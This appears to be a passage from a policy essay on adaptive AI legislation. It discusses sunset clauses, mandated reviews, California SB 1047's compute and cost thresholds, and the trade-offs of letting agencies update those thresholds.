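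Routine reviews have a weaker record. From 1976, about half the American states passed laws requiring periodic sunset reviews of their agencies. According to the Mercatus Center (2015), legislative staff or auditors usually carry out the review every four to twelve years and recommend ending, changing or keeping the law or agency. Gersen reports that the reviews took a lot of work, seemed to bring few benefits and soon fell out of favour. He cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who found that they had abolished only trivial regulations. A likely explanation, from Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, is that the first reviews eliminated agencies of little value and the remaining agencies then learned how to pass. Kysar (2011) goes further and argues that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

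Some temporary rules have led to revisions. In 2015 Portland, Oregon, let Uber and Lyft operate under a four-month pilot, which it later extended. Ranchordás reports that after six months the pilot produced recommendations for permanent rules, and that the companies must now meet requirements for insurance, citywide service and access for disabled passengers.

Portland's companies needed the city's permission to operate, so they had a reason to cooperate and to want a permanent settlement. This fits the argument of *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* that a temporary law's renewal depends on which permanent policy would apply if it expired, and on whether key legislators can accept that policy. In most of the United States, no rule would apply to frontier AI if a temporary safety law expired. Opponents would therefore only have to block its renewal, and developers would have little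 reason to help improve it.

The cheap, half-effective rule with an even chance of blocking a better one had a break-even value of 0.39. If a sunset clause cut the chance of blocking to one in ten, that value would fall to 0.16. But if the clause also created a one-in-five chance that the rule would lapse without a replacement before the capability arrived, the benefit would disappear and the value would return to 0.39.

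Sunset clauses may help bills pass. Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, estimate that adding one raised a bill's chance of passing by 60 percent on average in the Congress of 2007–2008, and by about 20 percent for the bills that had one. To isolate the clause's effect, they used the number of children each legislator had as a source of chance variation in who added one. This method works only if family size doesn't affect whether a bill passes in any other way, which is hard to check.

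A compulsory review avoids the danger of a lapse, because the law continues whatever the reviewer concludes, but for the same reason it is easy to ignore. The yearly reviews of the DNA guidelines led to changes because the National Institutes of Health could rewrite the guidelines itself. Where only a legislature can amend the rule, it can partly commit itself in advance to acting on a review. Gersen describes a 1979 bill from Senator Edward Kennedy under which the president would have sent Congress proposals for each group of agencies. If the committees had not acted within a year, the proposals would have gone to the floor of each house for a vote. Congress never adopted a general system of this kind, but a forced vote would suit an AI law well, because legislators would have to decide and the law would stay in force if they could not agree.

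AI rules would also need review much more often than every four to twelve years, the states' usual interval, because a quantity that doubles every four months grows about 4,000-fold in four years.

### SB 1047's two thresholds

A review may come too late to fix a bad definition, as the California Legislature's vetoed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) illustrates. The bill covered a newly trained model only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it and that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by further training a covered model, if that training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

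From January 2027, a state agency would have set both compute figures and updated them every year. If it failed to act, the old figures would have stayed in force. The agency could not have changed the dollar figures, which would have been adjusted only for inflation.

The law would have covered only models that met both the compute and cost thresholds, so the agency could have narrowed it freely but widened it only to a limited extent. However low the agency set the compute threshold, a model that cost $90 million would not have been covered. As computing got cheaper, a model would also have needed more compute to reach the cost threshold. If the price of computation halved, 10²⁶ operations that once cost $100 million would cost $50 million, and a developer could use twice as many before the law applied.

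Winter and Bullock argue that the cost threshold would have become "more or less obsolete" within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model.

That figure leaves out earlier experiments, staff, the purchase of chips and the further training that turned the base model into R1, so DeepSeek spent much more than $6 million to develop the model. But SB 1047 counted only the market price of the computation used in training, not salaries or chip purchases. R1 would have reached the threshold only if the omitted computation had cost about $94 million. Winter and Bullock are probably right that the bill would not have covered it.

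Calling the bill "obsolete" is still too strong. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so the bill would have continued to cover the most expensive models but missed cheaper ones that were nearly as capable. That gap would have existed even without DeepSeek. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell outside the bill.

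Winter and Bullock conclude that an agency could have updated the definition much faster than the legislature. Agencies can generally move faster, but SB 1047 fixed even the compute figures until 2027, two years after R1 appeared. Even with the power to lower the cost threshold, the agency could have reached a $6 million training run only by covering many of the smaller companies that the threshold was meant to exclude, according to Inside Global Tech.

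Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that updating can fix a poor measure. A threshold based on training computation leaves out the computation a model uses when answering, and it is hard to define. A regulator must decide whether to count failed runs or the computation that produces artificial training data, and two states with the same threshold could decide differently. Companies would also have a reason to keep models just below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a test based on a company's total spending on AI research or computation. This test would need updating less often because it does not depend on how any one model works, but it could miss a small company with a very efficient method.

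### What delegation costs

Companies lose some legal certainty when an agency can change a definition every year. A developer planning a training run in 2026 could not have known whether SB 1047 would cover the resulting model in 2027. The fixed cost threshold gave start-ups some assurance, which is probably why legislators did not let the agency change it. In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015), Ranchordás argues that some temporary uncertainty may be needed to keep laws in step with society, and so to provide certainty in the long run. But long-run certainty does little for a company that has to raise money this year. An agency could help by announcing changes several months before they apply, though it would then respond more slowly.

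Voters lose some control as well. Winter and Bullock accept that agencies are generally less accountable than legislatures, and that recent Supreme Court decisions have limited how much power Congress can delegate. They would keep the delegated powers narrow and have elected politicians supervise them. They also argue that an unprepared government may act far less democratically in an emergency.

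Supervision by elected politicians can be a weakness. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) would have required a nine-member board to approve the agency's changes. The governor would have appointed five of the nine and could have dismissed them at will. A governor who disliked the law could have used the board to raise the compute threshold until the law covered almost nobody, without asking the legislature to repeal it.

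Opponents of regulation dislike delegation because an agency can also extend a law. According to a California Assembly analysis, when legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet objections, they removed the attorney general's power to adjust its definition of a developer. Removing that power made the law easier to accept, but it will also make the law harder to correct.

The EU lets the Commission change the compute threshold but allows lawmakers to block the changes, which is a reasonable compromise. An American state could copy this and limit how far its agency may move the threshold in either direction. Legislators would still decide which kinds of companies and harms the law covers, and a governor who opposed the law could not make it ineffective just by changing the threshold.
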